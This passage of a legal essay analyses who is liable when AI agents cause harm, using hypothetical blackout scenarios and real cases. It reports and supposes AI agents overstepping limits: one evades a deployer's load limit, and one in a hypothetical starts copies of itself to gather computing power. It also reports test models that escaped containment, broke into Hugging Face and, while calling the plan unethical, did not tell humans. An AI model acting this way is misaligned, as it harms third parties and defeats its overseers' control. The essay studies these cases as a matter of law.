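|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, but they must prove a defect | Death, injury, psychological harm, private property and data | In force, for products marketed after December 9, 2026 |
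| AI LEAD Act | Yes for careless design or warnings; no for a defective condition or a broken promise | Death, injury, property damage, financial and reputational loss, mental anguish | Introduced September 2025, referred to committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes | Hacking by AI agents | Upcoming on October 1, 2026, according to Roll Call; already introduced, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* |
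| CLAIM Act | No | Harm that a developer's agents cause to third parties | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any unfinished bill would then have to be reintroduced. Other drafts would impose a duty of care, a concept from negligence law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on another Senate draft, which would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

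### The case for limiting developers' liability

Some politicians want developers to be liable in fewer cases than they might be under existing law. The Fulcrum summarizes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers should not be liable for a third party's misuse of their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. The misuse argument is strong in variant A, where the user, not the developer, chose to kill people. It is weaker in variant C if the developer knew that the safeguards were easy to remove, and it does not apply to variant B, which involved no misuse.

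Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would protect a developer from civil liability for a product's errors when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. The developer would first have to publish the product's known limitations and failure modes, and keep that information up to date. It would lose the protection for recklessness or willful misconduct. Lummis told NBC News that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for their own advice and decisions. A doctor who uses an AI system to read a scan, for example, has the training to question the result and knows things about the patient that the developer does not.

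The argument works best for advice. An engineer who asks a model for a switching plan can check the plan before using it, but cannot check every command that an agent sends. Publishing failure modes would still help, because most companies in Staufer and colleagues' index disclosed little about their safety tests. Developers might disclose more if they got something in return. They might also publish such a long list of possible failures that no engineer could tell which ones to worry about.

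Some opponents of new AI regulation still want developers to be held liable for harm. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, want developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products and think existing liability law would do more than new rules. Ball's (2025) draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would likewise reinforce the common law while preventing a patchwork of precautionary regulations for three years. This position depends on existing law being able to reach developers, and Weil doubts that it always can. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody might be liable for them. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that essential gaps in liability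 remain, especially for model developers.

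## The deployer, and how liability is divided

The victims of the blackout may well sue the deployer before anyone else. It is easy to find because it sold the agent and its name is on the user's contract. It also made several of the key decisions, including giving the agent control of loads across a whole region when a single town would have been enough for a trial. It could monitor the agent and switch it off. And because it earns money from every customer, it can include the cost of accidents in its price, which the victims cannot do.

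Financial regulators already reason this way. Hong Kong's banking regulator has told boards and senior managers that they remain accountable for every decision AI makes on a bank's behalf, according to an overview of AI agents and liability in the Solicitors Journal. The overview adds that answering to a regulator is different from owing damages.

A California law, AB 316, prevents deployers from defending themselves in court by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the system, Anita Srinivasan explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog. A deployer can still argue that it took reasonable care.

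After the incidents of 2026, a deployer will find it harder to argue that nobody could have seen the harm coming. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that if an agent might exceed its instructions, no responsible director could now approve it without limits on its authority and a way to withdraw that authority. They apply this even to agents that employees use without permission, because directors have a duty to find out what goes on in their company.

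### The employer analogy

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while driving his route, the cyclist can sue the delivery company without showing that it hired or trained him badly.

An employer can be liable even for conduct it has forbidden. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but the English judges held that it was liable if he had acted in the course of his job. Variant B looks similar. The agent broke the deployer's limit on switching loads, but did so to lower a customer's bill, which was its job. If the agent were an employee, the deployer would probably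 owe the whole loss, however good its rules were.

The user also gave the agent orders, but the deployer is much closer to an employer because it sets the agent's permissions and can stop it at any time. People who hire an independent contractor are not usually liable for the contractor's wrongs. Gabison and Xian explain that courts tell contractors from employees by looking at the contract and at how much control the hirer had. Someone who subscribes to an electricity-saving service has about as much control over the service's agent as over a plumber's apprentice.

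The analogy fails because vicarious liability makes an employer liable only for a wrong that an employee has committed. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it owes nobody a duty of care and cannot breach one. In a non-binding statement on English law published in July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, found the doctrine difficult to apply directly to AI systems, according to the Solicitors Journal. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee's use of AI. If one of the deployer's engineers carelessly gave the agent access to extra accounts, the deployer would be liable for the engineer's mistake. But if every engineer was careful, there is no wrong for the deployer to be liable for, and these are the cases in which victims most need a rule that doesn't depend on fault.

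A legislature could get around this by asking whether the agent's conduct would have been a wrong if a human employee had done it. Gabison and Xian also point out that a legal agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and current AI agents cannot give real consent. That matters a good deal for contracts but less for accidents, since it makes no difference to the cyclist whether the driver freely took the job.

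A more important difference is that a driver has his own reasons to be careful. He could lose his job or go to prison, and the company is also liable. An AI agent has no wages or freedom to lose, so any restraint has to come from the companies and people around it. This is a reason to make deployers' liability at least as strict as employers', although current doctrine makes it weaker.

Without vicarious liability, the victims have to show that the deployer itself was careless, either in choosing the agent or in supervising it. A deployer that bought the agent after watching a sales demonstration would probably lose on the first ground. One that tested the agent for a year but never looked at its logs might lose on the second.

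### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case of a company trying to avoid responsibility for its own AI concerned a discount on an airline ticket. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. A chatbot on the site wrote that customers could claim the reduced fare for bereaved travelers up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no such discount after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

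In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

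Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website, like any other page, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He did not use vicarious liability. He had little evidence about the airline's care because Air Canada gave him no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) describes it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

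If the deployer in the blackout argued that its agent was a separate entity, the argument would fail, as it did for Air Canada. But Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its relationship with a customer, and most of the people who lost power had never dealt with the deployer. Carelessness would also be harder to prove. Anyone at Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to, but it takes a lot of testing to find out that an agent will split its commands among several accounts.

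### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

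American forces used AI to help plan strikes, but no AI agent acted alone. Their software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources, suggests possible targets and helps staff plan attacks on them. Anthropic's Claude was one component. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it scanned and summarized documents. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations, in which a person selects the target and orders the strike. Nobody has reported that the software ordered this strike.

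The Pentagon had still not released its findings on November 26, so what the public knows about the causes comes mostly from unnamed sources. They describe failures at several points:

- Military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to people involved in the internal review who spoke to Bloomberg.
- Investigators found that staff had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that military computer systems did not exchange information. The Los Angeles Times reported this, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
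- Maven included the site among its recommended targets, and some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much, Bloomberg's sources said.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed human analysts for missing new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information that a school was there. He suggested that AI would probably have caught the mistake. The sources' account is compatible with the later reports, since people can fail to correct an outdated record, software can pass it on, and other people can then trust the software.

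The institutions involved have admitted very little. The Pentagon has published no explanation of the strike. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, denied in October that AI picks the targets and described targeting as a process (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and said a human makes the final decision. Amodei also said that using AI in the strike did not cross Anthropic's red lines, according to Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, which reprints the Russian state outlet RT. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently had no decisive part in choosing the target. The Pentagon has since replaced Anthropic's models after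 a dispute over the company's safeguards for military use.

A human decision at the end of the process does not settle who was responsible, because the person may have had little time to make it. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. On those figures, and assuming 40-hour weeks, the work per strike fell from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Other people also review targets, so this is not how long anyone spent on the school. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that targets are legitimate.

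Suppliers and buyers can also blame each other for what the software lacks, since the supplier can say it built what the buyer ordered and the buyer can say it relied on the supplier's expertise. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

### The problem of many hands

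If these reports are right, Minab is a severe case of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. Suppose that before such a strike, one person was slow to update a record, a second overlooked a note, a third approved a list too quickly and a fourth had cut the team that might have noticed the errors. None of these lapses would have killed anyone by itself. If each person deserves blame in proportion to their own lapse, the total blame may seem far too small for the deaths of more than a hundred children.

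People in such a chain also tend to rely on one another. An analyst may be less careful because a commander will check the target, while the commander trusts it because it came from an analyst. Software can make this worse if its users assume that it has checked the facts and its designers assume that the users will. These problems can also arise without AI. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

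One answer is to hold the institution responsible. An organization can be at fault for an arrangement that no individual chose, such as two databases that don't exchange information. Civil law makes this fairly easy in ordinary cases. The victims of the blackout would not have to identify the engineer who forgot to install a cap if they could show that a careful company would have had one. This makes the right party pay, but it doesn't make any particular employee responsible for installing the next cap.

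Holding an institution responsible works badly if nobody can sue it. Families of the airliner's passengers sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's air defense system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because American law bars damages claims over combat and the judges extended that protection to the contractors. The families of the children in Minab would face the same obstacle in an American court, whether they sued the Pentagon or its suppliers. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the airliner victims' families, but only after Iran had taken the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

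### Chains of agents from different companies

The many hands that contribute to a harm can now include several AI agents. Suppose the deployer's agent gets price forecasts from a second company's agent and sends switching commands through a third company's. The forecast correctly gives the minute when the price of electricity will fall, the switching agent promptly carries out every command, and the deployer's agent keeps each account under its limit. The grid still fails, and each company can show that its product worked as intended.

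Srinivasan identifies three legal doctrines that are hard to apply here. Product liability has rules for a manufacturer that assembles parts made by others, but they assume that somebody chose the parts in advance, whereas agents can pick their partners while they work. Vicarious liability requires someone who authorized the conduct, and no person selected this combination of agents. Courts can also divide a loss among several wrongdoers, but they would need to know what information each agent passed to the next, and most systems keep no such record. AB 316 stops a company from blaming its own AI's autonomy, but it does not specify which of three companies should pay.

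Even a single institution can lose track of what its software did. In March 2026 a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

A legislature could settle the matter in advance by naming one party that pays unless it can show that another was at fault. Srinivasan suggests, among other options, presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The deployer of that agent seems a better choice in the blackout, since it decided that the agent could recruit others for work on a power grid. It resembles a general contractor, who answers to the homeowner for the electrician he brought in. Gabison and Xian reach a similar result through existing law by treating an agent's poor choice of other agents as a failure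 to supervise that agent. Either presumption would give the company a good reason to keep records, since it could not pass on the bill without them.

### Paying a share or paying for everything

If several parties are liable, a court also has to decide how much each pays. Under several liability, each owes only its own share of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole loss from any one party, which can then try to recover the other shares from the rest.

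Suppose a court assigns 10% of the responsibility for variant B to the user, who ignored the agent's log, 30% to the deployer, which had installed no separate cap, and 60% to the developer, whose model evaded limits. The table shows what each would end up paying for the $20 billion blackout and for a smaller, $4 billion one.

| Party | Assets | Share | $4 billion loss, several | $4 billion loss, joint and several | $20 billion loss, either rule |
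|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Almost nothing | 10% | About $0 | About $0 | About $0 |
| Deployer | $1 billion | 30% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer | $5 billion | 60% | $2.4 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Victims recover | | | $3.4 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |

In the smaller blackout, the user can't pay his $400 million and the deployer is $200 million short of the $1.2 billion it owes. The victims lose that $600 million under several liability, whereas the developer has to cover it under joint and several liability. The rule therefore determines who bears the risk that a wrongdoer can't pay, and it seems fairer to put that risk on another wrongdoer than on people who did nothing wrong.

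The choice of rule makes no difference for the $20 billion blackout, or for any loss above about $8.3 billion, because every party runs out of money under both rules. The gap between the rules is widest for a loss of $6 billion, where victims recover $1.4 billion more under joint and several liability.

Under several liability, the victims' compensation also depends on which company was more at fault. If the deployer's share were 60% and the developer's 30%, the victims of the $4 billion blackout would recover only $2.2 billion for the same harm, caused by the same companies. A developer could therefore limit what it pays by selling through small deployers and leaving as many decisions as possible to them. Contracts between the companies could shift the cost again, but the victims are not parties to those contracts and can't rely on them.

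Critics of joint and several liability usually object that a party with a small share of the fault may have to pay for nearly everything. Many American states have limited the rule for this reason, some by applying it only to defendants with at least half of the fault. Under that threshold, the developer would still have to cover the whole $4 billion with the shares in the table, but it would owe only $1.2 billion if its share were 30%.

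The objection is much stronger for the larger blackout. Suppose the court moved five percentage points of fault from the developer to the grid operator, for letting software control so much load without a human's consent, and the operator had $15 billion. Under several liability, the operator would pay $1 billion, and the victims would recover $7 billion in all. Under joint and several liability, they would recover the full $20 billion, but the operator, with 5% of the fault, would pay $14 billion of it. The operator would probably try to get that money back through higher electricity rates, and the people who had lost power would then pay for part of their own compensation.

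## When the agent pursued goals nobody gave it

In variant D, the agent caused the blackout while pursuing an aim of its own. Suppose the model learned in training to gather computing power because this had often helped it finish tasks. During a power shortage, the agent switched off loads across the region to keep electricity flowing to a data center where it had started extra copies of itself, and the sudden switching brought down the grid. The user had only asked for a lower bill. The deployer had forbidden the agent to start copies, and the developer had never wanted a model that gathers computing power.

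This is the hardest case because no person chose the agent's goal or how it pursued it. People can therefore be blamed only for how they handled the risk that the agent might pursue a goal of its own.

The user could do the least about that risk. He had no way to examine the model for unwanted aims, and wanting a lower electricity bill is ordinary. He did something wrong only if he ignored a sign of trouble, such as a charge for servers he had not ordered.

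The deployer couldn't see the aim either, but it didn't need to. A cap on total load, enforced by separate equipment, works the same way whether the agent is trying to save money or to power a data center. The deployer made a mistake if it relied on the agent's obedience alone.

Only the developer could have influenced the agent's goal, because the goal came from training. The developer's blame depends on what it looked for and what it found. A developer that searched hard for signs that the agent would pursue its own goals and found none did little wrong, but one that released the model after seeing a test agent start copies of itself knowingly risked other people's lives.

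### The Hugging Face incident

The closest real case so far is the attack on Hugging Face, the open-source AI platform, in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, to see how well they could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do. The models got out of the isolated test environment, broke into Hugging Face and took the test's solutions from its database. KQED points out that the models were told to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company.

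The incident falls somewhere between variants B and D, since OpenAI set the test, but nobody wanted or ordered the harm.

The earliest dates below come from a complaint by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that later sued OpenAI, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By May 26 | Agents in the test environment reach the internet, according to LASST |
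| June 26 | Agents take control of an internal software tool, according to LASST |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes the compromised tool offline, according to LASST |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests, according to LASST |
| July 10–11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agent was responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models did it |
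| August 26 | OpenAI and the research nonprofit METR publish reports on the incident |

The known harm was small. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that the models had also accessed four accounts on other services. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

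For five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the public did not know who was behind the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still could not tell which model was involved. The events showed what the agents did but not who was running them. OpenAI could make the connection because it had records of its own tests. Someone who ran such agents privately and kept quiet might never have been identified, and the threat of punishment does little to deter people who expect to stay unknown.

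Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its own statement, OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both could be partly true if the security team noticed something odd but didn't understand it until Hugging Face got in touch.

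Once OpenAI came forward, nobody had to argue about which party was responsible. OpenAI had trained and run the models, written their task and removed their safeguards, so it was the developer, deployer and user. The dispute is about whether OpenAI was careless and what its staff knew.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch the filters off. A test with them on would have shown little about what the models could do if someone else removed them. But a company that runs such a test has to rely on containment, much as a laboratory that grows a dangerous virus relies on its seals.

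OpenAI can argue that its containment was reasonable. The test environment gave the models no direct access to the internet, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. This is like the version of variant B in which the deployer installed a separate cap and the agent found a flaw in it that no tester had noticed. If those were the only facts, OpenAI might have taken reasonable care and been unlucky.

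LASST's dates make that harder to believe. If they are right, agents had been reaching the internet for about six weeks before the attack, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days after it took the compromised tool offline. The flaw may have been unforeseeable in May, but by July 7 the company had reason to expect another escape. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had got out. Legally, missing a sign is negligent at most, while understanding a sign and ignoring it may be reckless.

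### LASST's lawsuit

LASST sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. This appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another during the test and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

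LASST mainly alleges that OpenAI violated California's hacking statute, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. The statute lets the owner of a hacked computer sue for damages, but the owner here, Hugging Face, is not a party to the case. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action.

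LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over unlawful or unfair business practices. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the incident when they should have been working on other projects. In 2023, California's supreme court accepted that diverted staff time could count as a loss, in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna. OpenAI may still argue that briefing people about AI incidents is part of the normal work of a group like LASST.

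LASST must prove more than carelessness to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The restart on July 7 is useful evidence that staff knew the agents could get out, but weaker evidence that they knew the agents would break into another company. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if they believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Restarting a test too soon doesn't obviously meet the second condition.

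LASST also argues that OpenAI unfairly makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. This claim may not depend on what OpenAI knew. It fits variant D better than the hacking claim does, because a company can impose a risk on strangers without knowing what its agents will do. But "unfair" is vague, and a judge may hesitate to use it to set safety standards for AI research.

The suit asks for injunctions and attorneys' fees but not damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide. One injunction would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, including through its agents. California law already forbids this, but the injunction would add the threat of contempt of court. Because it would cover only knowing access, OpenAI could respond to a second incident as it might to the first, by saying that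 nobody there knew. An order to keep such tests off any network connected to the internet would be easier to enforce.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called Hugging Face a serious incident but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI entities in the same court on November 16, 2026. His complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against a condition that endangers many people. Unlike LASST, the attorney general can sue without having lost anything.

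The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea of rogue AI, alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes a further accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

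The complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring. The state could win on that point by showing that OpenAI's practice did not match its statements, without proving anything about the agents' aims or what staff expected them to do. But a ruling on this ground would not apply to a developer that had made no such promises.

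The nuisance claim goes further because it treats the testing itself as a danger to the public. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a ruling that paint manufacturers had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier. The companies later settled for $305 million. The court required proof that they had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint, but not that they wanted to poison anyone. In variant D, knowledge of a hazard is much easier to prove than an intention to cause a blackout.

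Lead paint, however, was already on the walls of particular houses, and someone could remove it. The danger that California describes comes mostly from tests that OpenAI has not run yet. To remove that danger, a judge would have to decide how the company should contain its models, with little settled practice to go by.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the risky practices. It's hard to say what profit a failed test produced, particularly as OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype. Bonta is also seeking civil penalties, which under the Unfair Competition Law can reach $2,500 for each violation. The maximum would be $1.75 million if a court counted one violation for each of the 700 agents, or $42.5 million if it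 counted one for each of the 17,000 recorded events. One of the largest AI companies could easily pay either amount, so an order that slowed its research would probably worry it more.

Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to other labs is a weak defense against a charge of carelessness. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the crews of two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If every lab has identified the problem, each will also find it harder to claim that it came as a surprise.

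Both cases were at an early stage in early December 2026. OpenAI's answer to the state was not yet due, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond to a complaint, and LASST's case was about two months old. Neither suit would compensate victims. If the July attack had caused a blackout, the families of anyone killed would have had to bring their own claims.

### What AB 316 leaves to prove

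LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. Under section 1714.46, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the blackout, this applies to the developer, the deployer, the user and the person who removed the safeguards in variant C. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law as a guardrail to ensure accountability when AI causes harm.

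The law removes a defense but doesn't create a new ground for suing anyone. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, people were already responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. The victims of variant D would still have to prove negligence under that rule, and the defendants would keep most of their arguments.

| Issue in a negligence case | What AB 316 changes | What happens in variant D |
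|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Nothing | Easiest to show for deaths and injuries, though courts sometimes limit duties when a whole region loses power |
| Lack of reasonable care | Nothing | Victims must find a precaution that someone should have taken |
| Causation | A defendant can't say that the agent's own choice relieves it of liability, but may offer other evidence about causation | Victims must still show that the missing precaution would have prevented the blackout |
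| Foreseeability | Nothing; the law expressly allows evidence about it | Probably the main dispute |
| Shares of fault | Nothing; a defendant may point to other people and companies | The developer and the deployer can still blame each other |

The row on foreseeability gives defendants a way around AB 316. The developer may not tell the court that the agent acted by itself, but it may argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen that a model trained to save electricity would start gathering computing power. Both arguments rest on nearly the same facts, because the agent's autonomy made its behavior hard to predict. So AB 316 helps victims most where someone should have expected the harm, and least in the purest versions of variant D.

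AB 316 still prevents a developer from arguing that an agent's choice relieves the developer of liability, as a person's free choice to commit a crime can relieve someone who was careless earlier. Without the law, that argument would get stronger as agents became more independent, and a developer would gain legal protection by making its agents harder to control.

The law's wording may be a problem for LASST, because it covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". The agents attacked Hugging Face, and LASST lost only working hours, so OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't apply. If that argument succeeded, OpenAI could try the defense that its agents acted on their own, but it would have to explain why that should excuse a company that switched off their safeguards.

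### The English approach

English law reaches a similar position without a new statute. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the group of lawyers and academics that doubted whether an employer's liability for its staff could extend to AI, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately, so it covers variants B and D but not variant A. Its main conclusion, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), is that existing law can largely deal with such harm without a special regime for AI. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement isn't binding, though courts with no precedents to follow may well find it useful.

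Victims who have no contract with the company, as in the blackout, would usually rely on negligence. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that the requirements of duty, breach and resulting harm will be easy to apply in many cases. They are unlikely to be easy to apply in Variant D, because English negligence law does not cover harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

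Two older cases show how wide that exception is. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, welders' sparks set the oil alight, and a wharf burned down. The judges accepted that no reasonable person would have expected that oil to burn on water, so the company that had chartered the ship was not liable for the fire. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The boy won because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have predicted the explosion.

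The developer in variant D would compare the blackout to the burning oil, since nobody had imagined an agent diverting power to copies of itself. The victims would compare it to the lamp, because an agent that controls a region's electricity may switch it wrongly and people may die, whatever the agent's reason. *Hughes* seems the better comparison if the deployer neglected to set a separate cap, because the cap would have worked without anyone guessing the agent's aim.

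Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version of the statement says more than the draft about non-delegable duties. Someone with such a duty remains liable if the person they hired to carry it out was careless, even if they chose that person well. An English hospital, for instance, can't always escape liability by sending a patient to an outside contractor. If a court decided that keeping a region's power on was such a duty, a grid operator that relied on another company's agent might have to pay for that company's carelessness. It is less clear what would happen if nobody at either company had been careless.

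### Why hacking law may leave no one guilty

A person who was negligent can be sued for damages. To punish someone for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, an American prosecutor would probably start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Some of its offenses cover damage the hacker caused recklessly or even by accident, but only if the access was intentional.

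This requirement makes sense for people because it protects someone who mistypes a web address or follows a bad link, and human hackers nearly always mean to get in. It works badly for an agent, which can break into a system without anyone having intended it to. OpenAI's staff intended their models to hack, but only inside the test. If nobody there meant the models to enter Hugging Face's computers, nobody intended the access that the statute punishes.

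If the evidence in LASST's complaint is accurate, the agents came closer to having a guilty mind than anyone at OpenAI did. The complaint cites METR's finding that some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical" and did not try to notify humans. Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written those words before breaking in, a prosecutor could have charged the employee and probably the company. American law can hold a company guilty of crimes that its staff commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. But an agent is not an employee or a legal person, so its written reasoning doesn't give the company a guilty mind.

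The doctrine of innocent agency doesn't solve this problem, because it requires a guilty person behind the agent. Here the people may be innocent, and the agent can't be guilty, though it apparently understood what it was doing. Gabriel Weil warned that nobody might be liable in cases like this.

His warning is right about hacking but may be too broad for disasters. Prosecutors could look for knowledge or willful blindness among the staff who restarted the tests on July 7, although the evidence so far points more to haste. If an attack killed people, prosecutors could charge manslaughter instead, which generally requires recklessness or gross carelessness about life rather than an intention to break into anything. In 2020 the electricity company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained power line started a wildfire in California.

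PG&E's fine was about $3.5 million, and no individual went to prison. A prosecutor in variant D could hope for a similar conviction if the developer's staff had seen test agents start copies of themselves but released the model without telling deployers. If the staff had seen nothing, there would be no crime to charge, and the law would treat the deaths as an accident, which may well be correct.

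### Foreseeability after the published incidents

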